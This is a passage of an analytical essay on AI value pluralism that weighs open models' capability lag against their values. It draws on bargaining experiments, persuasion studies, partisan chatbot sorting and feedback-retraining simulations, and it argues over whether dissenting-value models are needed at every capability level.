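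| Customers | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| US companies (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | 19% | about 4%, calculated from average prices |
| Databricks | November 2026 | 31% | – |

Vercel's figure had been 13% in April and Databricks' 7% in July. Menlo's had been 11% a year earlier. OpenRouter and Vercel attract developers who like to switch between models, and according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and never appear in OpenRouter's data. Menlo's lower figure is therefore probably closer to the figure for the whole market, although Menlo's stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to prefer a low one.

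The timing of the rise fits the idea of thresholds. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. If they are right, demand would have jumped when open models became good enough for a particular kind of paid work. Rising bills may also explain the rise. Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, has moved about 40% of its AI work to open models, and aims for 70% within a year.

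### Buyers rarely mention values

Buyers don't mention moral or political outlook among their reasons for choosing open models. Menlo's report lists price and control. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists the ability to audit and modify a model, privacy, security and cost. Executives in The Decoder's survey, however, gave data security as a reason for staying with closed models. Menlo also reports that only 10% of AI developers further train the models they use, so most companies that adopt an open model keep the values it came with.

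The growth of open models in business is therefore weak evidence that people want dissenting values. Much of the traffic comes from agents rather than people, and 观察者网 reports that agents now account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter.

Roleplay and storytelling come closer to a choice of values than other uses of open models. HackerNoon's *Beyond the Hype* reports that in OpenRouter's own 2025 study, they made up about 52% of the tokens that open models processed. HackerNoon attributes this to open models having fewer content filters than commercial ones. If so, many people accepted a weaker model because it would do things that stronger ones refuse. But *State of AI*, by a16z, the venture-capital firm that worked on the study, lists the dominance of roleplay "across models" as a question for researchers, so filters may explain only part of it. Fiction is also an easy case for a weaker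 model, since a less clever story doesn't cause anyone to lose a dispute.

### Bargaining through unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an unusually direct test of a competitive task. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to bargain, then turned the answers into instructions. The agents, each with a $100 budget, posted offers and haggled on the company's chat system for a week, and nobody could step in once they had started.

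The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a fifty-fifty chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus versions was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the goods afterwards.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the 161 items that sold in more than one version, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was $20.05, so the weaker agent cost its user about an eighth of the price on either side. One broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, sold for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was.

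The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

Instructions didn't make up for the difference either. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice to colleagues. After Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices, telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to what people paid or received.

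The gap between the two models was not enormous. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it described the model as about as good at coding as Claude Sonnet 4, which came out that May. That put Haiku roughly six months behind Opus 4.5 at coding, about as far as the best open models trail the best closed ones. But the traders were friendly colleagues with little at stake, and a professional opponent might exploit a weak agent much more. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its more expensive model gets better deals.

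Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *The Automated but Risky Game*, an experiment without human owners. They had different models negotiate over consumer products as buyers and sellers, and some models consistently got better deals than others. Some agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable terms, which an owner who wasn't watching would discover only afterward.

This gives the teacher little reason to avoid her dissenting model, because she can use a frontier assistant to haggle when selling a bicycle, where its views on religion hardly matter. She has a problem only when a task is competitive and also involves her values, such as asking the school to excuse her from teaching a lesson that conflicts with her faith.

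### Persuasion depends less on size

The evidence on political argument is more encouraging than the bargaining results, even though political argument is both competitive and value-laden and so could be the worst case for a weaker model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with almost 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, that measured how far a conversation with a model moved people's opinions.

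Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions did so by as much as 27%. Making the model larger or having it tailor its arguments to the individual mattered less. After training to persuade, a small open Llama model from Meta, with eight billion weights, became about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A model of that size runs on a home computer, so a group with little money could turn an open model into an effective advocate.

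The advocate might not be honest. The methods that made models more persuasive worked largely by putting more information into the conversation, and they also made the models' claims less accurate. If the teacher's model won arguments this way, she could repeat false claims to her school board. The experiments also tested each model on its own, while people in a public debate hear both sides. If frontier developers also trained their models to persuade, the smaller advantage from size would matter again.

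### Where values enter the work

The teacher isn't competing with anyone when she asks for moral advice. Her model has to understand her situation, know her tradition and follow a fairly long conversation. Fine-tuning on that tradition might make a weaker model better at this than a frontier one. AT&T says that open models fine-tuned on its own data match or beat closed models on its tasks, though that is a company's account of its own decision.

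People have long taken moral questions to a local priest or an older friend without first looking for the cleverest person available, mostly because they trust that adviser to care about the same things. If the teacher sees her model in the same way, its fit with her values matters more to her than the extra capability of a frontier assistant. Still, there is something to the objection that advice is never simply good enough because a wiser adviser is always better, especially for a hard question on which the authorities of her faith disagree.

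Education is a threshold task when the aim is for pupils to learn something. It is competitive when they are preparing for an exam that ranks them against each other, such as one for a limited number of university places. Families who chose a weaker tutor because it shared their faith would then put their children at a disadvantage if other families had a stronger one. They could avoid much of this disadvantage by using the frontier tutor for mathematics and the one that shares their faith for history or literature.

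Looking up what the parties propose on school funding is also a threshold task. The quality of the answer probably depends more on which sources the model searches than on its general ability, as the tests of Grok suggested. But a campaign that wants to answer its opponents within the hour is competing with them, so it would want the strongest model it could get.

Law is one of three kinds of work that more often need a frontier model, because it is usually competitive and involves a lot of reading. Mozilla reports a test in which models had to find several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, which is several thousand pages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%. The teacher's correspondence with her school would be far shorter, so she would lose less by using a weaker model than a lawyer with a roomful of documents would.

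In medicine, a mistake can be serious and hard to see, so the teacher could split the task. A frontier assistant could explain the treatments and their risks, and her own model could help her weigh them in light of her faith. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey already use both open and closed models, and Infostart describes a data-centre company that divides its work between them by sensitivity and complexity.

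Splitting a task between models works only to the extent that facts can be separated from values, and a frontier assistant's values could affect which treatments it mentions. However, the models Chandak and colleagues tested usually mentioned the values on both sides, so a patient could use the explanation and ignore the recommendation.

Long autonomous work is harder to split, because an agent makes many small choices that nobody checks. Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 100 steps without a mistake in about 37% of attempts, compared with about 13% for an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time. Mozilla estimates that both open and closed models can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, that only closed models can handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and that neither can handle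 longer ones. The upper limit has probably risen since, because the estimate relies on a closed model from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6. "Can handle" here means succeeding about half the time, so the weaker model would fail more often even on tasks under eight hours.

### When somebody else picks the model

The teacher's choice of assistant doesn't help her much when someone else chooses the model. If a hospital used one model to recommend treatments to all its patients, the recommendations would reflect the model's values whether or not the patients shared them. Suppose doctors are split 55 to 45 on a case. If 1,000 patients with that case saw different doctors, about 550 would hear one recommendation and 450 the other. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested usually gave the same answer at least nine times in ten, so with a single model 900 or more would hear the same recommendation.

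Something similar can happen to job applicants. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all qualified applicants. If they decide independently, an applicant has about a one in a thousand chance of being rejected by all ten. If they all use the same screening model and it always makes the same judgment, all ten reject the same half. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a model can make hiring worse overall, even when the model is more accurate than each employer would be alone. An applicant would benefit if some of these employers used a different model, even a slightly less accurate one.

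Businesses are choosing open models for price and control, and few retrain them, so the spread of these models won't by itself produce more variety in AI values. Companies that switch to a weaker model keep the savings, while its mistakes may affect applicants or customers who never agreed to its use.

People need other protections against models they didn't choose. European data protection law, for example, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and in many cases lets that person ask for a human to intervene. A right like that would help the teacher if her school's assistant had misfiled her complaint. She would still have to explain to a person why the assistant was wrong, and the school might use a frontier model to prepare its reply.

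## How users sort by politics and by capability

Many people could face the teacher's choice between a stronger assistant and one whose values suit them better. Their choices determine who uses the dissenting models. They may also change those models, because developers can retrain a model on its users' ratings.

### Choosing along party lines

In 2026, Michael Heseltine and colleagues tested whether political identity affects which model people pick. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) report the results in a companion paper, *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. The 1,884 American participants judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one in a task that paid them for accuracy. Some saw the systems' real names, and others saw neutral labels.

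Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one. Payment should have narrowed the gap, since anyone who only wanted the money would have picked the model they expected to be right most often.

Participants may have been loyal enough to their side to risk losing money. Or they may have believed that the model that favored their side was more accurate, and so not thought they were giving up any accuracy. The paid task came second, after participants had seen the systems' answers, so the wider gap may have little to do with the payment. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much accuracy anyone would knowingly give up.

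When participants chose again, 71% returned to a model they had preferred earlier, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random. Showing real names instead of neutral labels raised the rate from about 65% to 77%, calculated from figures that Törnberg and colleagues derive from the experiment. The researchers caution that people may return to a model out of habit, but also because they like its politics or think it is good.

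In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), He, Horne and Nevo studied a choice that did make some people less accurate. They built two fact-checking chatbots on the same model, GPT 5.1. One searched only left-leaning news sites and was told to reflect a liberal outlook, while the other searched only right-leaning sites and was given conservative instructions. Both also had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. In one experiment, 293 people read a short list of example outlets for each bot, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, then chose a bot to check eight political headlines.

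Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates. Among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one. Only about 106 participants were conservatives, so the 64.2% figure could be off by nine points either way, but conservatives still seem to have been less likely than liberals to choose the bot that shared their politics.

The right-leaning bot was slightly less accurate. Across two experiments it labelled 80 to 86% of true headlines correctly, compared with 88 to 91% for the left-leaning bot. The remaining verdicts were wrong or inconclusive. The gap was smaller on false headlines, at 85 to 91% compared with 90 to 91%. He and colleagues attribute the bots' accuracy partly to the sources each could search. When a bot got a true headline wrong, people's trust in that headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale.

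The participants didn't know about the difference in accuracy when they chose, so they can't have decided to accept it. The result still matters to the teacher because her congenial model could also be less accurate without her noticing.

In the other experiment, 412 people used both bots, and a bot's politics made little difference to how much it changed their trust in a headline. The main exception was that a politically distant bot raised trust less in true headlines that were far from the reader's own politics. Given a choice, people evidently prefer a bot that shares their politics, but they learn nearly as much from one that doesn't when they have no choice.

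### Grok and Perplexity on X

Similar sorting happens outside experiments. On X, people can ask Grok or Perplexity to check a post by mentioning the bot's account, so the two are about equally easy to reach. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed all 1,671,841 such requests made in English from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

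When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In another 13.6% of cases, or about one in seven, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so the verdict a person received depended on which bot they chose.

Neither party lost much accuracy by sorting this way. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched human fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64% of the time. So these figures can't show what Republicans would do if Grok were clearly worse.

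Part of the sorting seems to be a response to Grok's name. In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that partisans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew the source was Grok, but found no such split for Perplexity. Grok's answers may also have been less conservative than its reputation. Free Systems reports that Americans judged it the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. Republicans on X were turning to Grok during those same months. But raters in the Stanford study of 24 models saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, so Grok's place in the ranking is uncertain.

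The people who rated Grok may also not have seen the version that answers on X. Renault and colleagues found that the developer version agreed with human fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. But many Republicans may have been choosing Musk's brand and getting roughly the same values as everyone else. That might make people feel represented, but it wouldn't give the teacher an assistant that reasons from her starting points.

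People may also like neutral answers more than their choice of brand suggests. Polarization Research Lab reports that in another part of the 24-model study, researchers added a simple instruction asking the models to be neutral. People then saw less left-wing slant, especially if they were Republicans, and said they were more satisfied. But *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an article in the Free Systems newsletter, cites research suggesting that people prefer chatbots that share their politics, even though these chatbots leave them less informed. Both findings can be true if people dislike a slant against them more than they like neutrality for its own sake.

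### Choosing by task

People also choose assistants by task. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026 and asked which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task. ChatGPT was the main assistant overall for 58% of users, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. For coding, though, Claude's share was 33%, close to ChatGPT's 39%.

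Programmers who choose Claude seem to be sorting by capability, since coding is one of the uses in which a stronger model is most obviously better. But they may also choose it for the software around the model or because their colleagues use it.

Four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different main assistants for different tasks, as the teacher could.

Few people use the assistants with the clearest political reputations as their main assistant. About 20% of Zou's respondents had used Grok in the past month, but only 1.8% used it as their main assistant. If Republicans make up half of AI users, fewer than 4% of Republican users could rely mainly on Grok, even if all its main users were Republicans. The open-weight DeepSeek was the main assistant for 0.6% of respondents. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*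 (2026) reports a similar pattern among all American adults, of whom 44% ever use ChatGPT, 8% Grok and 6% Claude.

Political sorting is probably stronger in the experiments than in the market because the experiments remove other reasons for choosing an assistant. Participants had no saved conversations to lose and no subscription to cancel, and the fact-checking task was political, unlike most AI use. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, only 13% said they used chatbots to get news.

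Political sorting could still grow. In the same survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said they weren't confident that American companies would develop AI responsibly, but the parties had hardly differed two years earlier. People who avoid a company for political reasons may also never find out whether they would like its product. Zou found that 41% of people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Some of that difference must come from people who already trusted Claude deciding to use it.

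### Retraining on a partisan audience

If an assistant's users lean one way and its maker retrains it on their ratings, the assistant may start to lean that way too. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on feedback from invented audiences, one 90% Democratic and 10% Republican and the other the reverse.

The researchers took the 500 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys that divided the parties most. For each question, the original model wrote eight answers, each selecting one of the options. The researchers then drew 50 synthetic users from the audience. Each synthetic user preferred the answer whose option had the most support among real members of her party and rejected the one with the least. The researchers fine-tuned each copy on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer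 and less likely to give the rejected one.

The researchers tested the copies on 160 other questions that divide the parties, without telling them anything about who was asking. The copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, chose different answers on 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for the French model Mistral-7B. The researchers repeated the whole procedure five times for each model, and every time the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

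The effect sometimes spread to new subjects. When the researchers left all the questions on a subject, such as economic policy, out of the training, the two copies of Qwen still disagreed on 34 to 40% of the questions about it, depending on the wording of the instructions. The Mistral copies shifted consistently only on economic policy and welfare, and the GPT-OSS copies often disagreed in ways that didn't follow party lines.

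When the researchers cut training from two passes through the data to one and used a third of the learning rate (which sets how far each step changes the weights), the copies disagreed on only 3.1% of the questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. So the percentages from the stronger training show what feedback can do, but they are weak evidence of what it does in commercial products, whose makers disclose little about how they use feedback.

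The synthetic users were also more partisan than real people. If 60% of Republicans favour one option and 40% another, every synthetic Republican prefers the first. The researchers never trained two copies on the same feedback, so some of the disagreement between copies could be chance. But chance wouldn't move them in the expected direction every time.

The effect almost disappears if the models learn from a common audience. In a smaller experiment using a Qwen model with half a billion weights, Törnberg and colleagues replaced more and more of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the general population. The copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when their feedback was separate, 16.9% when half of it was shared, and 3.8% when all of it was. The researchers ran each version only once, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the direction is clear.

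Törnberg and colleagues see pooling as a way to prevent fragmentation, but it would also remove one way that models with different values might develop. Pooling doesn't make a model neutral, as the paper acknowledges, because somebody has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. Andrew Hall told Stanford GSB that offering models with different politics would mean that no company was dictating values to everyone, but he also asked whether it is good to have an AI that only tells people what they already believe.

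### When sorting and retraining feed each other

To find out what happens when choice and retraining repeat, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models. Each user has a fixed political position x between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Half the users are centred on −0.4 and half on 0.4. The models' positions, z, start close to 0. In each round, a user gets this utility from a model:

$$U = -\alpha\,|x - z| + \rho \cdot (1 \text{ if she used it last time, otherwise } 0)$$

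Here α measures how much political distance bothers her, and ρ is a bonus for staying put, which the main simulation sets to zero. She usually picks the model with the highest utility, but with some randomness, so a small advantage makes a model only slightly more likely to be her choice. Each model then moves:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta\,(\bar{f} - z) - \lambda z$$

Here f̄ is the average feedback from the model's current users, η is how strongly the model responds to it, and λ pulls every model back toward the centre. With the main settings (η = 0.05, λ = 0.01), a model whose audience always averaged 0.3 would settle at 0.25. If λ were 0.05, it would settle at 0.15.

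In the simulation, small differences between models attracted slightly different audiences. Feedback from those audiences pushed the models further apart, which sorted the audiences more sharply in the next round. The models' final positions correlated at 0.974 with their starting ones, so small initial leans largely determined where each model ended up. None of the simulated companies intended this divergence. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own users, the models stayed close together.

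Whether the cycle takes off depends on α, which Törnberg and colleagues could only estimate roughly. In a choice between two models, a 19.9-point gap between the parties means about 60% of people pick the model that suits their politics. That fits α = 2 if users see a certain distance between the models, and α = 4 if they see half that distance. The main simulation uses 4, near the top of the plausible range. In their simulations, the models drifted apart under some plausible combinations of settings but not others.

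The audiences in the fine-tuning experiment were also much more partisan than Heseltine and colleagues' results imply. If the parties were the same size and 60% of each chose the model closer to their politics, each model would have a 60/40 audience. In the simulation's terms, that audience averages 0.08 from the centre, a quarter of the 0.32 for a 90/10 audience. The cycle also requires users to notice the differences that the fine-tuning produced and change models because of them, which nobody has tested.

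### Adding capability

The four simulated models are equally good, and users care only about politics and perhaps habit. Real users also care whether a model can do the work. A simple extension of the formula leaves out habit and adds a term for capability:

$$U = -\alpha \times \text{political distance} + \kappa \times \text{capability}$$

The capability term uses points on an index such as Epoch AI's, and κ is how much each point matters to the user. No study provides a value for κ, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a user is at 0.4 on the political scale, with α = 2. A derivative of an open model is also at 0.4 and a closed frontier model is at −0.3, so the closed model is 0.7 further from her. The closed model is 12 points more capable, slightly more than Tülu 3's likely distance from the frontier when it came out. The derivative's advantage in utility is then

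$$2 \times 0.7 - 12\kappa = 1.4 - 12\kappa$$

and she picks it with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.4 - 12\kappa)}}$$

If κ = 0.05, she picks the derivative with probability 0.69. If κ = 0.2, the probability is 0.27. The two models are equally attractive when κ is about 0.12. The size of the capability gap changes the result a lot for someone who needs a strong model and only a little for someone who doesn't:

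| Capability gap | Probability of choosing the derivative, κ = 0.05 | Probability of choosing the derivative, κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 points | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 12 points | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 18 points | 0.62 | 0.10 |

The political distance can change too. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shift toward a user who states her politics, and an instruction to be neutral might also bring the closed model closer to her. If the difference in distance fell from 0.7 to 0.4 and the gap stayed at 12 points, the probabilities would drop to 0.55 and 0.17.

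### Sorting by both at once

Suppose that 1,000 people share this user's politics, but half need little capability (κ = 0.05) and half need a lot (κ = 0.2). About 480 choose the derivative, and 72% of them are from the low-need half. About 520 choose the closed model, and 70% of them are from the high-need half. Because everyone has the same politics, the difference between the halves comes entirely from how much they need a strong model. Most people in the high-need half accept an assistant with the usual values.

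Stronger political conviction has the opposite effect. If a person needs capability as much as anyone in the example (κ = 0.2) but political distance bothers her twice as much (α = 4), she picks the derivative with probability 0.60, in which case she does demanding work with a weaker tool. Someone on the left at −0.4 is 0.7 closer to the closed model than to the derivative, so she gets both the strongest model and the values she prefers.

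This sorting could also change the closed model. Suppose its audience consists of 1,000 people at −0.4 and 1,000 at 0.4, and 480 of the second group leave. The audience's average position moves from 0 to about −0.13. If the company retrained the model on the remaining users' ratings by the simulation's rule, the model would settle near −0.1 instead of at the centre. The conservatives who stayed because they needed a strong model would then be using a model further from their own views.

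The derivative would move the other way only if its maker collected ratings. A company that runs its own chatbot, such as Gab, could collect them. But when people run a downloaded model on their own machines, its maker never sees what they think of the answers.

No published study appears to have directly observed users sorting by both politics and capability. Heseltine and colleagues varied names and the order of questions, but not how capable the systems were. The bots in the study by He and colleagues differed in accuracy, but participants didn't know that when they chose. Zou's coding figures suggest that users sort by capability, but people who use Claude for coding may have any politics, and some may ask Grok about the news. If many people use different systems for different tasks in this way, they would be sorting more by task than by person, and fewer of them would have to accept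 a weaker tool for everything.

Törnberg and colleagues propose an experiment in which people choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies of a model without knowing which is which. Researchers could extend it by making one copy more capable, telling participants how large the difference is, and paying them for accuracy. If they varied the political distance and the capability gap separately, they could estimate α and κ for the same people.

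## Does pluralism require a choice of values at every capability level?

We can use the sorting formula to estimate how much capability a person would give up for an assistant that shares her values, but not to decide whether she should have to give up any. On the every-level view, she shouldn't.

Several people took similar positions in 2026. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, by Thinking Machines, a company that trains models and sells tools for fine-tuning them, comes closest. It argues that human judgment "needs to shape models that compete on the frontier", and that if a single organisation settles an AI's values, however well, others will want to capture that power. The company earns money when customers put their own values into a model, so it gains if readers agree.

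In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an AI safety researcher argues that no party, including the AI itself, should have a "monopoly on intelligence". In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) calls for a research commons with enough computing power for frontier work, so that scientists don't have to join one of a few private labs, though he concedes that it would not match the largest labs' budgets. Both writers care more about who holds power over AI than about the values in any one model.

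In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and others recommend "keeping the frontier plural". But they also advise organisations to save frontier-scale capability for "genuine frontier problems" and run smaller, specialised models for everything else, which is nearer to the sufficiency view. The signatories have their own interests. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia benefits when many firms train models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. (Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind.)

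None of these writers argues that every capability level needs its own choice of values.

### The argument in four premises

The following argument for the every-level view is therefore a reconstruction, and nobody named above has put it forward in this form.

1. Models carry values that affect what their users believe and do.
2. Pluralism means that people can act on their own values without undue cost.
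3. Using a model that lags behind the frontier is a cost.
4. For some tasks in which values matter, that cost is undue.

If all four premises are true, pluralism requires a choice of values at the capability levels those tasks need, which may not be every level. Suppose the frontier is at 10 on some scale, the teacher's lesson plans need a model at 3, and her medical choice needs one at 6. A dissenting model at 6 can do both jobs, so the premises give her no reason to demand another at 7 or 10.

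Her dispute with the school is different if the school's lawyer uses a frontier model. She then needs a model near level 10, and if the lawyer upgrades to one at level 12, she needs one near 12. So a single competitive task that involves her values can mean she needs a choice of values among the most capable models.

A defender of the full claim needs a further premise. One candidate is a prediction that at every level, including each new frontier, there will be some value-laden task that people can't do acceptably with anything weaker. Another is the moral principle that any disadvantage a person suffers because of her values is undue, however small. The principle would make the prediction unnecessary, but it is very hard to accept because it implies that a country fails at pluralism whenever kosher meat costs more than other meat. Rawls opposed publicly funding the pilgrims' journeys for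 much the same reason. The every-level view therefore depends mostly on the prediction.

### Do a model's values change anything?

A sceptic can say that an assistant's outlook barely matters. In an experiment by He and colleagues, people who used a politically distant fact-checking bot learned nearly as much as people who used a congenial one. Andrew Hall writes that AI output seems able to shape people's attitudes to policy, but that nobody yet knows whether it does so more than other media.

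In his Free Systems article on AI's political architecture, Hall also gives three reasons why AI might matter more than a newspaper: people treat it as an adviser, they can't see the assumptions behind its answers, and it increasingly makes decisions for them. The third is the best reply to the sceptic because it doesn't depend on AI persuading anyone. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, likewise warns that political bias in a model could directly influence what an agent built on it does.

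If the teacher asks an agent to find a summer camp for her son, for instance, it might look at forty and show her three. She reads no arguments and her opinions stay the same, but the agent has used some idea of what makes a camp good to rule out thirty-seven camps she never sees.

Thinking Machines adds that each lab uses its previous flagship model to produce training data for the next one and to judge the new model's answers, so each generation inherits the last one's traits. Thinking Machines is describing its competitors here, but if it's right, someone who dislikes a model's outlook will gain little by waiting for the same lab's next release.

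The claim that models' values matter is strongest for delegated decisions, and weaker models fall furthest behind on long delegated jobs. This overlap is the best available support for the prediction the every-level view depends on.

### Having an option and having a say

People who accept that models' values matter may still deny that pluralism is about how much someone must give up to act on their own values. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that producing many outputs, serving many users and collecting many preferences are not enough for pluralism, because a system that does so can still impose one way of understanding the world on everybody. The paper calls this "ontological flattening". On its account, pluralism is stronger when the communities an AI affects help define what counts as a good answer, and when institutions let them revise that definition.

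In answering the teacher's medical question, an assistant might offer a religious perspective beside a secular one and present both as preferences for the patient to rank. But her faith may not regard a duty as a preference. A conservative derivative with frontier capabilities could make the same mistake if nobody from her community had helped build it.

This objection gives a reason to want more than a choice of models, but the choice still matters because people who have a say in a shared model can be outvoted and then need another model to use. The objection does show that even a full range of frontier models might leave some people without pluralism.

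### A lag that keeps coming back

Another objection is that a lagging model's disadvantage is small and temporary. Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley in July 2026 by approaching the performance of the American frontier, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicts that the largest open models will fall short of the best closed ones in plenty of uses and work "remarkably well" in countless others. If the teacher's tasks are among the latter, she loses little by using a lagging model.

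But the lag starts again whenever the frontier moves. An Interconnects review of trends in open models describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep unlocking more valuable tasks. The number of tasks that remain out of reach at any moment is roughly

$$\text{tasks out of reach} = \text{new tasks per year} \times \text{wait in years}$$

If, for illustration, frontier models gain four new value-laden tasks a year and dissenting models can do each one eight months later, then after five years frontier models will have gained 20 such tasks and dissenting models will be able to do about 17 of them. The gap shrinks each year as a share of everything AI can do, but dissenting models are always missing the newest two or three tasks.

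How much that matters depends on what the newest tasks are. By "valuable" Interconnects seems to mean worth paying for, and a good deal of recent progress has been in programming and mathematics, where the teacher's outlook hardly matters. If the newest task is managing a family's medical care, that outlook matters a lot. Even a short lag can do harm if it comes at the wrong time. Someone who receives a diagnosis in month three gets no help then from a model that won't be good enough until month eight.

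### Minority tastes and undue costs

Waldfogel's work on radio suggests that no market serves minority tastes as well as majority ones. People who watch television in Welsh have fewer programmes to choose from than people who watch in English, yet few would conclude that Britain lacks pluralism in television. A defender of the sufficiency view can ask why AI should meet a higher standard.

An adviser that people consult every day may shape their judgment more than most goods do, and societies treat some goods with that kind of influence differently. The British public, for example, pays for S4C, a Welsh-language television channel that its audience could hardly finance alone. But nobody expects S4C to match the BBC's budget, so the comparison supports public funding for a good alternative, but not a right to an equally capable one.

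The reply is much stronger for competitive tasks. If the teacher loses a dispute about her religious convictions because those convictions led her to a weaker assistant, the loss seems undue in a way that a shorter list of programmes does not.

Even here, she may not need a dissenting model. A lawyer can argue well for a client whose beliefs he doesn't share. Anthropic's constitution asks the same of Claude, and a frontier assistant that can do this would let her fight the school on equal terms. But the assistant's own outlook might weaken its case, perhaps by leading it to concede points that her community would regard as essential. Thinking Machines claims that when users' values reach a model only through a prompt, surface features change "while the deeper habits remain", but it offers no measurements.

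A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this. Researchers could have a frontier assistant and a dissenting derivative argue the same side of value-laden disputes, then ask people who agree with that side and people who don't to judge the arguments. If both groups clearly preferred the frontier assistant's arguments, the every-level view would lose its best example.

### One balanced model for everyone

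If people want fairness more than agreement, one balanced frontier model might serve everyone. Americans in the Stanford study, whatever their party, gave their highest ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. Rozado similarly recommends that models stick to facts and avoid taking sides on lawful questions of value that divide people along party lines.

Balance also has drawbacks. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports Hall's warning that a neutral stance could reinforce the status quo, which is a kind of slant. Some matters of fact or principle may also need to take priority over people's sense that an answer is slanted.

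Another question is who decides what counts as balance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published studies of their own models' political bias, using their own models as judges. Hall objects that a biased model may not detect its own bias, that AI ratings often differ from those of real Americans, and that the public won't trust companies to grade their own models. He suggests using ordinary people's ratings instead. That would be better than self-grading, but an average of many Americans' ratings of left and right would hardly show whether an answer does justice to the teacher's theology.

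Governments may also want to choose models' values. Brookings describes a Trump administration executive order that requires models bought by federal agencies to show "ideological neutrality". The order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. People who think those concepts are accurate would find a compliant model slanted. The Brookings researchers consider true neutrality unattainable, though they think developers can reduce slant.

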